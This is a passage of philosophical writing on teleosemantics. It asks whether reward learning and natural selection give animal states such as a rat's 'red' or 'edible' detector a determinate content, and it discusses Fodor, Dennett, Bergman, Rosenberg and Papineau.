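The rat may also meet Allen's conditions with "red" as X. Suppose that at dusk the rat runs towards a brown berry, comes closer, sees the colour properly and turns away. It has detected an error about colour, and with practice it might learn to wait for a better look. Allen's conditions would then support crediting the rat with both concepts. That may well be right, but we still need to know which concept the activation of S1 expresses when the rat bites. The conditions concern errors in telling Xs from other things, so we can't apply them until we know which of the rat's responses count as errors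 *about X*. For example, biting a bead in good light is an error if X is food, but not if X is red.

Allen and Hauser write that their experiments would not let them specify exactly what an animal's concepts are about. In a footnote, they add that behaviour notoriously cannot distinguish an animal that takes something to be a C, and treats Cs in a certain way, from one that takes it to be a D and treats Ds in that way. They think this is a problem for deciding *which* concept an animal has, but not for deciding whether it has any. The self-correction version, however, needs the criterion to determine which concept the animal has.

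It is also unclear what counts as detecting an error. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, all learning depends on the difference between what happened and what the animal expected. If registering that difference is enough, every animal that learns by reward detects its errors, and self-correction is the same as revision. If the animal has to represent its own earlier response as mistaken, far fewer animals are likely to detect their errors.

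Research on animal metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states, bears on the stricter reading. Typically, experimenters make some trials very hard and give the animal the option of skipping a trial. An animal that skips the trials it would probably have got wrong may be monitoring its own uncertainty. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues review such work with apes, capuchins, macaques, a dolphin, pigeons and rats. They accept that simple associations could produce the same behaviour in some of these tests, for instance if an animal learned to avoid stimuli that had often gone unrewarded. Even a test that ruled out such associations would show only that the animal was unsure, not what it was unsure about.

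Making self-correction necessary for content would also have an odd result. Suppose an injury stops a trained rat's synapses from changing but leaves everything else as it was. The rat bites the same things as before, for the same reasons, and will now go on biting beads forever. If content requires self-correction, the injury has removed the content of the rat's state. It is more plausible that the rat still takes the beads for food but can no longer find out that they are not.

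### Only actual rewards affect learning

All three versions rely on what would happen in situations the rat never met. *What Darwin Got Wrong* argues that such situations cannot matter on Skinner's theory, because only actual rewards for actual behaviour can affect learning. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call this restriction *locality*. A change the experimenter will make to the reward schedule on Tuesday does not affect the strength of any habit on Monday. Rewards that were merely likely, that went to another animal, or that the learner would have received if it had behaved differently also have no effect. The rat never bit a blue berry, so the food in blue berries had no effect on its brain.

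They exempt creatures with minds, such as the taxpayer deterred by the thought of jail. But the rat's S1 is supposed to get its content from rewards alone, so locality seems to apply to it. The objection would then be that something which had no effect on S1 cannot help determine what S1 represents.

The best reply is that the unmet situation does not cause anything. A thermometer that has never been above 30 degrees would read 80 in hot enough water, and this is true now because of how the thermometer is made. Likewise, the rat would bite a red bead because N1 fires at red things and S1 connects N1 to feeding, and that connection survived because of actual rewards. Locality allows past events to have effects if they leave traces in the present, and the connection is such a trace. Fodor accepted this kind of reasoning when he agreed that the structure of a sorting machine determines what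 would have passed through it.

This reply works well for the first response, and it extends to the revision version once we specify the trials. The pigeon's present strengths and saliences determine that it would follow red after one series of trials and the triangle after another, but not which series matters. To settle that, we would need a fact about the pigeon's surroundings, such as how the hopper works, and that fact is not in the pigeon's brain.

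Fodor raises another objection in a footnote comparing theories of selection with behaviourism. Behaviourists such as Gilbert Ryle identified mental states with dispositions because dispositions, unlike past rewards, cover cases that never arose. Fodor points out that states with different contents can cause the same behaviour, and states with the same content can cause different behaviour. A rat whose state means "edible" and a rat whose state means "red" might both bite a red bead, the first because it mistakes the bead for food and the second because the bead is red. If so, what each rat would do does not distinguish the two states.

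Some learners can run their own experiments, which *What Darwin Got Wrong* notes, in its replies to critics, that natural selection cannot do. A child who suspects that only the red buttons on a toy make a noise can press a blue one to see. This actually separates the properties, so locality is no obstacle. But the learner has to try it, and a rat that has always found enough food among the red things has little reason to try anything else.

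### Whether content still comes from history

If present dispositions fix content, a learner's past rewards matter only because they helped produce those dispositions. Suppose two rats have eaten the same berries in the same order, and both bite a red bead when they first meet one. The first rat stops after three beads, while the second, which has a gene that slows its learning, is still biting after 300. If we test them at 50 beads, the revision version assigns the content "edible" to the first rat and "red" to the second. This seems wrong, because the second rat seems to be a slow learner rather than one that represents a different property. The case for different contents is stronger when the learners' first responses differ, as with the two pigeons, because each pigeon's brain has connected a different property to the behaviour.

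Two rats could have different histories and the same dispositions. Suppose one learned to bite red berries, which fed it, and the other lived in a box where every red thing was wax and a colour sensor released food whenever the rat bit one. Suppose also that their brains are now alike in every way that affects how they respond and learn. In the same field, they would bite the same things and learn the same lessons, so any purely dispositional theory must give their states the same content. But the first rat's rewards depended on food value and the second's on colour, so if specificity fixes content, only the first rat is wrong when it bites a wax bead.

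The dispositional theory is appealing here because an observer could not tell the two rats apart by their present behaviour. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment adds to its appeal. Lightning strikes a swamp and by pure chance assembles a perfect physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, behaves exactly as Davidson would but has never learned anything. If content depends on history alone, Swampman's states represent nothing, which many philosophers find very hard to believe.

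However, connections with different histories can have the same content. Garson and Papineau suggest that behaviour animals first learn can come under genetic control over many generations, because any gene that makes the behaviour easier to learn is an advantage. A rat that learned to eat red berries might therefore have a distant descendant born with the same connection. Garson and Papineau hold that the inborn connection would represent in an entirely analogous way, though its function came from natural selection rather than learning. Both connections lasted because they got animals fed, so a historical theory can give them the same content.

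A historical theory also allows for malfunction, as it did with the deformed heart. If an injury makes S1 respond to blue things, the rat will start biting inedible blue objects. Under a historical theory, this can count as S1 misfiring. But if present dispositions alone fix the content, S1's activation has come to mean "blue" and is correct every time.

A theory could combine the two sorts of fact, using the learner's history to set the standard for success and failure and its dispositions to choose between candidates that the history leaves tied. This would explain why the injured rat is in error and why "gred" is not a serious candidate for a rat whose vision is not sensitive to the date. It would not decide between "red" and "edible", because the rat's dispositions before feedback favour "red" and the dependence of its rewards favours "edible". It would also not help with a pigeon for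 which red and triangular are equally salient. That pigeon finishes training with a strength of 0.5 for each property, and would peck as readily at a plain red key as at a triangle on black. If a timer controlled both the display and the hopper, the pigeon's rewards depended on neither property, so neither its history nor its dispositions can break the tie.

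## Accepting that learned content is partly indeterminate

A pigeon whose history and dispositions favour "red" and "triangular" equally is a problem only if its state must have exactly one content. Some philosophers think that certain states have no single content, and that a theory describes those states correctly when it leaves their content indeterminate. Daniel Dennett defends this kind of view for minds in general, and Bergman defends it for simple minds like the frog's.

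### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes an American soft-drink machine that enters a state, Q, when someone inserts a quarter. A metal disc of the right size and weight also puts the machine in Q. Dennett holds that this is an error only because the people who designed and use the machine want it to accept quarters. Suppose the machine then goes to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size, weight and metal as the American coin. If a local drinks company chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, Q's function is now to detect those coins, and an American quarter counts as a fake, even though nothing inside the machine has changed.

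Fodor and Dretske would accept all this about a machine but say that people are different. Dennett replies with another machine. Someone who wants to live in the 25th century builds a robot to protect their hibernating body until 2401. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans, and it may end up pursuing goals that its owner would have hated. If its states still get their meaning only from the owner's purposes, Dennett thinks that our states are no better off, since natural selection built our bodies to preserve our genes. His argument then goes as follows:

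1. What a machine's state means depends on what the state is for, and nothing inside the machine settles that.
2. Natural selection designed people and other animals, so what their states mean also depends on what those states are for.
3. Natural selection has no mind, so it had no intention that could tell us what a state is for. We can only ask what the state does well and how that would have helped.
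4. If two answers are equally well supported, no further fact makes one of them right.
5. So no further fact settles which of the two corresponding contents the state has.

Dennett applies this conclusion to human beings. Members of an imaginary tribe say "glug" when they come across an invisible, explosive gas in their marshes. The gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, which is also a gaseous hydrocarbon, and they call it glug. Dennett thinks there is no fact about whether they have made a mistake. If the visitor taught them chemistry, they would have to start using "glug" either for methane alone or for both gases, but that would not show what they had meant before.

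Dretske thought that learning could give a robot's states definite meanings. Dennett answers that if trial and error within one life could do this, so could trial and error over many generations. But he thinks natural selection often leaves functions indeterminate.

The argument's weak point is the step from two equally well-supported answers to no right answer. A murder can leave evidence that fits two suspects equally well, even though one of them did it. Dennett himself says that anyone who thinks eyes are for seeing must accept that there is selection *for* features, and on Sober's account such selection depends on what caused reproductive success. There can be a fact about the cause even if nobody can discover it. If the tribe's word "glug" was useful because it kept torches away from the gas, what mattered was that the gas would explode, which favours "explosive gas" over both of Dennett's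 candidates. His conclusion is much more convincing when the causes themselves are tied, as they were for the pigeon with the timer.

### Bergman's case for several contents

Bergman argues from the disagreement about simple states such as the frog's:

1. To judge a theory of content, we need some prior idea of which contents it should assign.
2. Philosophers have incompatible ideas about the frog's state, and appeals to intuition cannot show whose are mistaken.
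3. The purposes of attributing content do not settle the matter. Content should make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours "fly" or "food". It should also reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small, dark, moving thing".
4. Each candidate picks out a condition that really did help to explain why the frog's ancestors succeeded, and the rival philosophers agree about this.
5. The best explanation of the disagreement is that the state has several contents, and that philosophers are arguing over which one to call "the content".

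The argument for indeterminacy doesn't rest on disagreement alone, which would be poor evidence. Both sides accept the same facts about the frog's eyes, food and ancestors, and they do not seem to be waiting for a discovery that would prove one of them wrong. A supporter of the producer view could still say that one candidate content is more useful to neuroscience, but Bergman can accept that without calling it the only content.

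Having several contents is not quite the same as having indeterminate content. If the frog's state means both "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing", there is a fact about what it means, and it is a mistake to ask which *one* is right. Bergman thinks indeterminacy is best understood as having several contents. He contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that several sets of attributions can each describe a person's thoughts completely. For Bergman, a description of the frog's state that mentions only one content is incomplete.

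Bergman also compared the frog's state with vague words. Nobody can say exactly how little hair makes a man bald, but "bald" plainly does not apply to a man with a full head of hair. Similarly, the frog's state might mean "fly" or "food", but nobody thinks it means "distant helicopter". This limited indeterminacy is much less alarming than Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus", which seems to leave every future use of a word open. Bergman's later paper, *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (2024), concludes that vagueness is most likely a different phenomenon. That weakens the comparison as a reason to believe in indeterminate content, but it does not affect the point that indeterminacy can have limits.

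Other philosophers are still looking for a single answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* treats indeterminacy as one of the main reasons people doubt that a naturalistic theory of content can succeed. Withrington (2024) proposes an answer in the title *Frogs recognize prey*.

### The first wax bead

One reason to accept that a learned state has several contents is that we attribute content to explain success. If an animal's state is correct, the behaviour it guides tends to work. The red things the rat encountered were always edible, so it may seem that "red" and "edible" explain its successful bites equally well, and that nothing could favour one over the other.

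When the rat first bites a red wax bead, the bite fails. If S1's activation means "edible", it was incorrect, which explains the failure. If it means "red", it was correct, and to explain the failure we have to add that this red thing was not food. This difference existed before the bead, since the rat's earlier rewards depended on food value and not on colour. So the premise is false as it stands, because two properties can always occur together without explaining success equally well.

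Anyone who claims that the state has several contents has to appeal to something besides success. "Red" helps explain when the rat bites, and "edible" helps explain when biting succeeds. If both kinds of explanation matter equally, there is a case for giving the state both contents. Supporters of the consumer view will say that explaining success matters more, and the bead example does not refute them.

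The premise is more plausible for "sweet" and "calorific", because either property can reward the rat without the other. The rat's first encounters with only one of the properties therefore give us no reason to choose between them, and it seems sensible to stop looking for such a reason.

Critics may worry that a state with several contents could never be wrong. The table below gives the verdicts for S1, including cases where a stray discharge in N1 activates it when the rat meets something blue.

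| What the rat meets when S1 is active | If the content is "red" | If the content is "edible" |
|---|---|---|
| Edible red berry | Correct | Correct |
| Red wax bead | Correct | Incorrect |
| Edible berry dyed blue | Incorrect | Correct |
| Blue wax bead | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The state is right about the ordinary berry and wrong about the blue bead, whichever content it has. In the other two cases it is right in one respect and wrong in another. Bergman accepts this and says that such states can be correct to different degrees and in different respects. He adds that the candidate contents complement one another, because "red" and "edible" are both usually true of the things the rat bites. A state that meant both "an insect is there" and "no insect is there", by contrast, could not guide an animal at all.

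This is a problem because philosophers usually think that truth is all or nothing. Bergman suggests that a state can be correct without being true, perhaps because only language-like representations are true or false, or because truth belongs to propositions and one state can correspond to several of them. He admits that he then has to explain how we call something true by uttering a sentence. The problem is small for the rat, since nobody needs to say that its state is true, but it would be larger for human beliefs.

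### How rewards narrow the range of contents

Bergman uses *indeterminacy profile* for the set of contents that a theory allows a state to have. A reinforcement history can shrink a state's set without reducing it to a single content.

| What the rat bites | Does it get food? |
|---|---|
| Round red berry | Yes |
| Long red berry | Yes |
| Round blue bead | No |
| Long blue bead | No |

This history excludes "blue", because no bite at a blue thing brought food. It also excludes "round", because round and long things brought food equally often. "Red", "edible" and "not blue" all remain, because each correlates perfectly with food. The content of S1 is therefore partly determinate. The rat clearly errs if S1 becomes active at a blue bead, but nothing yet settles whether it errs if S1 becomes active at a red bead.

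More varied rewards can shorten the list further. Suppose the rat also bites red wax beads, which give it no food, and edible yellow berries, each as often as it bites the other things. Food now follows two thirds of its bites at red things and one third of its bites at other things, so ΔP for "red" falls from 1 to 1/3. ΔP for "not blue" falls to 3/4, while ΔP for "edible" is still 1. If content depends on what makes bites succeed, only "edible" is left among these candidates.

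Varied rewards do not have the same effect on the producer view, because on that view content depends on what S1 responds to. If the rat learns to ignore shiny things, the producer view's candidate changes from "red" to something like "red and dull", while the consumer view's candidate is still "edible". But fewer beads now activate S1, so the two candidates differ in fewer cases. More variety would not help decide between sweetness and calories, because the rat would still be rewarded for pellets with only one of them.

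If a content is partly indeterminate, later learning may make it more definite instead of revealing or replacing it. If nothing in the rat's early history favoured "sweet" over "calorific", and its body later stopped responding to sweetness without calories, its state might come to mean "calorific". Dennett describes the tribe's chemistry lessons in the same way. But indeterminacy does not excuse every early mistake. The pigeon that had earned food only for wheat was already wrong when it first pecked a bead.

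The list stays short only if we leave out contrived properties such as "gred". Bergman thinks that teleosemanticists can assume a distinction between natural and contrived resemblances, because many other parts of philosophy need one too. That is reasonable, but it means that the rewards alone do not impose all the limits. He also discusses a problem from Martínez, in which a frog sees a speck that moves too fast for its tongue to catch. No past success involved such a speck, and several rules could fit all the past successes while giving different results for this speck. The content may therefore be less determinate in cases beyond what the animal can do.

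### The opposite conclusions of Fodor and Rosenberg

Fodor and Alex Rosenberg both accept that if selection or reinforcement gives states their content, that content is not determinate. Fodor holds that thoughts do have determinate content, and infers that theories based on selection or reinforcement are false. He takes the reality of mental content for granted, and remarks that there is no point in worrying about how states with content evolved if there are none.

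Rosenberg argues that physics has no place for real purposes, and that only one physical process, random variation followed by filtering, can produce the appearance of purpose. Learning by reward works in the same way within a single life. Because beliefs and desires have functions, only a process of this kind could have given them content. He adds that after about 50 years nobody has produced a successful theory of content that relies on causes alone. Since selection cannot give a state one definite content, he infers that neural states in both frogs and people lack definite content.

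Rosenberg's own defence of Darwin suggests that this goes too far. Haemoglobin carries oxygen and is also red. He holds that it would have been selected against if it had carried oxygen badly, but need not have been if it had merely failed to be red. This is because of the laws of physics and chemistry and local conditions on Earth. But the same kind of fact shows that the rat's meals depended on the berries' food value and not their colour. Such facts do not always leave exactly one candidate, but they exclude many of the contents that Rosenberg thinks selection must leave open.

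He could reply that selection only removes traits and never favours them, as he argues elsewhere in his defence of Darwin. Neutral traits survive along with useful ones, so a trait's survival does not show that it was useful. The loss of the rat's second synapse fits this description well. But rewards also strengthen the connections that lead to them, so learning does more than remove connections.

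Fodor's premise is much more plausible for people than for rats. Most people feel sure that they can think about food without thinking about redness, but few could claim to be sure that a rat can. If the premise covers only human thought, it is compatible with a theory on which rewards give the rat's state a partly determinate content. The premise would count against that theory only if human thoughts got their content in the same simple way.

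### Whether indeterminacy spreads to beliefs

Bergman accepts that human beliefs have determinate contents. He argues that even a simple version of teleosemantics can explain this, because beliefs take part in inference and the frog's state hardly does.

Bergman begins with how a state arises, and adopts Dretske's argument that if an animal can learn new signs of something, its state represents that thing and not the signs. He imagines a frog that learns to ignore small dark things when it has just heard the pop of an air gun. If its state meant "small, dark, moving thing", this frog would be failing to represent things that it should, even though it had got better at finding food. It seems more natural to say that the state was about food (or flies) all along. Schulte objects that the content might have changed instead. Bergman notes that this objection also applies to Dretske, and does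 not claim to have answered it.

Bergman then turns to what a state leads to. The frog's state always leads to snapping, so any condition that snapping needs to succeed could be its content. But a belief can lead to different actions. Someone who believes that the berries in a bowl are edible might eat them, offer them to a guest or decide not to buy more, so the requirements of any single action can't supply the content. All these uses of the belief normally go well if the berries are edible, and Bergman thinks that this condition is the content.

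The content of the rat's states is somewhere between the frog's and the person's in how determinate it is. If NT fires at the sight, smell or feel of a berry, Bergman's first point counts against "red" as the content of that firing. But NT always leads to feeding, so his second point doesn't help us choose between "edible", "sweet" and "calorific". S1 has only one cause and one result, so neither point narrows down the content of its activation.

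Bergman compares his argument with the one Papineau (1998) makes in *Teleosemántica e indeterminación*, the Spanish translation of an English paper. Papineau holds that animals without beliefs and desires are too simple to have states with definite contents, and that a belief's content is the condition that ensures that whichever desires it combines with are satisfied. Bergman thinks this account of belief is too strict, because a true belief does not always get people what they want. The account also needs a separate explanation of what desires are for, and Bergman doubts that Papineau has given one.

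Bergman's version avoids those assumptions, but it still requires beliefs with different contents to be useful for different purposes. "Red" and "edible" meet this requirement, since believing that the berries are red helps someone who wants to match a curtain, and believing that they are edible helps someone who wants lunch. Anyone who uses both beliefs in enough ways will succeed with one and fail with the other.

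The rabbit case is harder. Suppose one person wants a rabbit and believes there is one in the hutch, while another wants undetached rabbit parts and believes there are some in the hutch. Both will open the hutch, and both will get what they want on exactly the same occasions. If the contents of all their other beliefs and desires differ in corresponding ways, further inferences will not distinguish them either. Inference could fix a single content here only if some of the states it connects already had determinate contents.

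Language might supply these. English speakers count one rabbit where they count many rabbit parts, which looks like a clear difference in use. But Quine worried that a translator also has to interpret the words for "one" and "same", and could do so in a way that cancels the difference. Words would also need a source of meaning other than their users' thoughts. Rosenberg thinks they have none that would help, and that if thought is less determinate than it seems, language is too. Bergman leaves language out of his argument.

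People may still feel certain that they are thinking about rabbits. Dennett thinks that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, so this certainty settles nothing. His view is hard to believe, but the certainty is difficult to use as evidence, because a person has to use the word "rabbit" to state it, and the disagreement is about what that word and the thought behind it represent.
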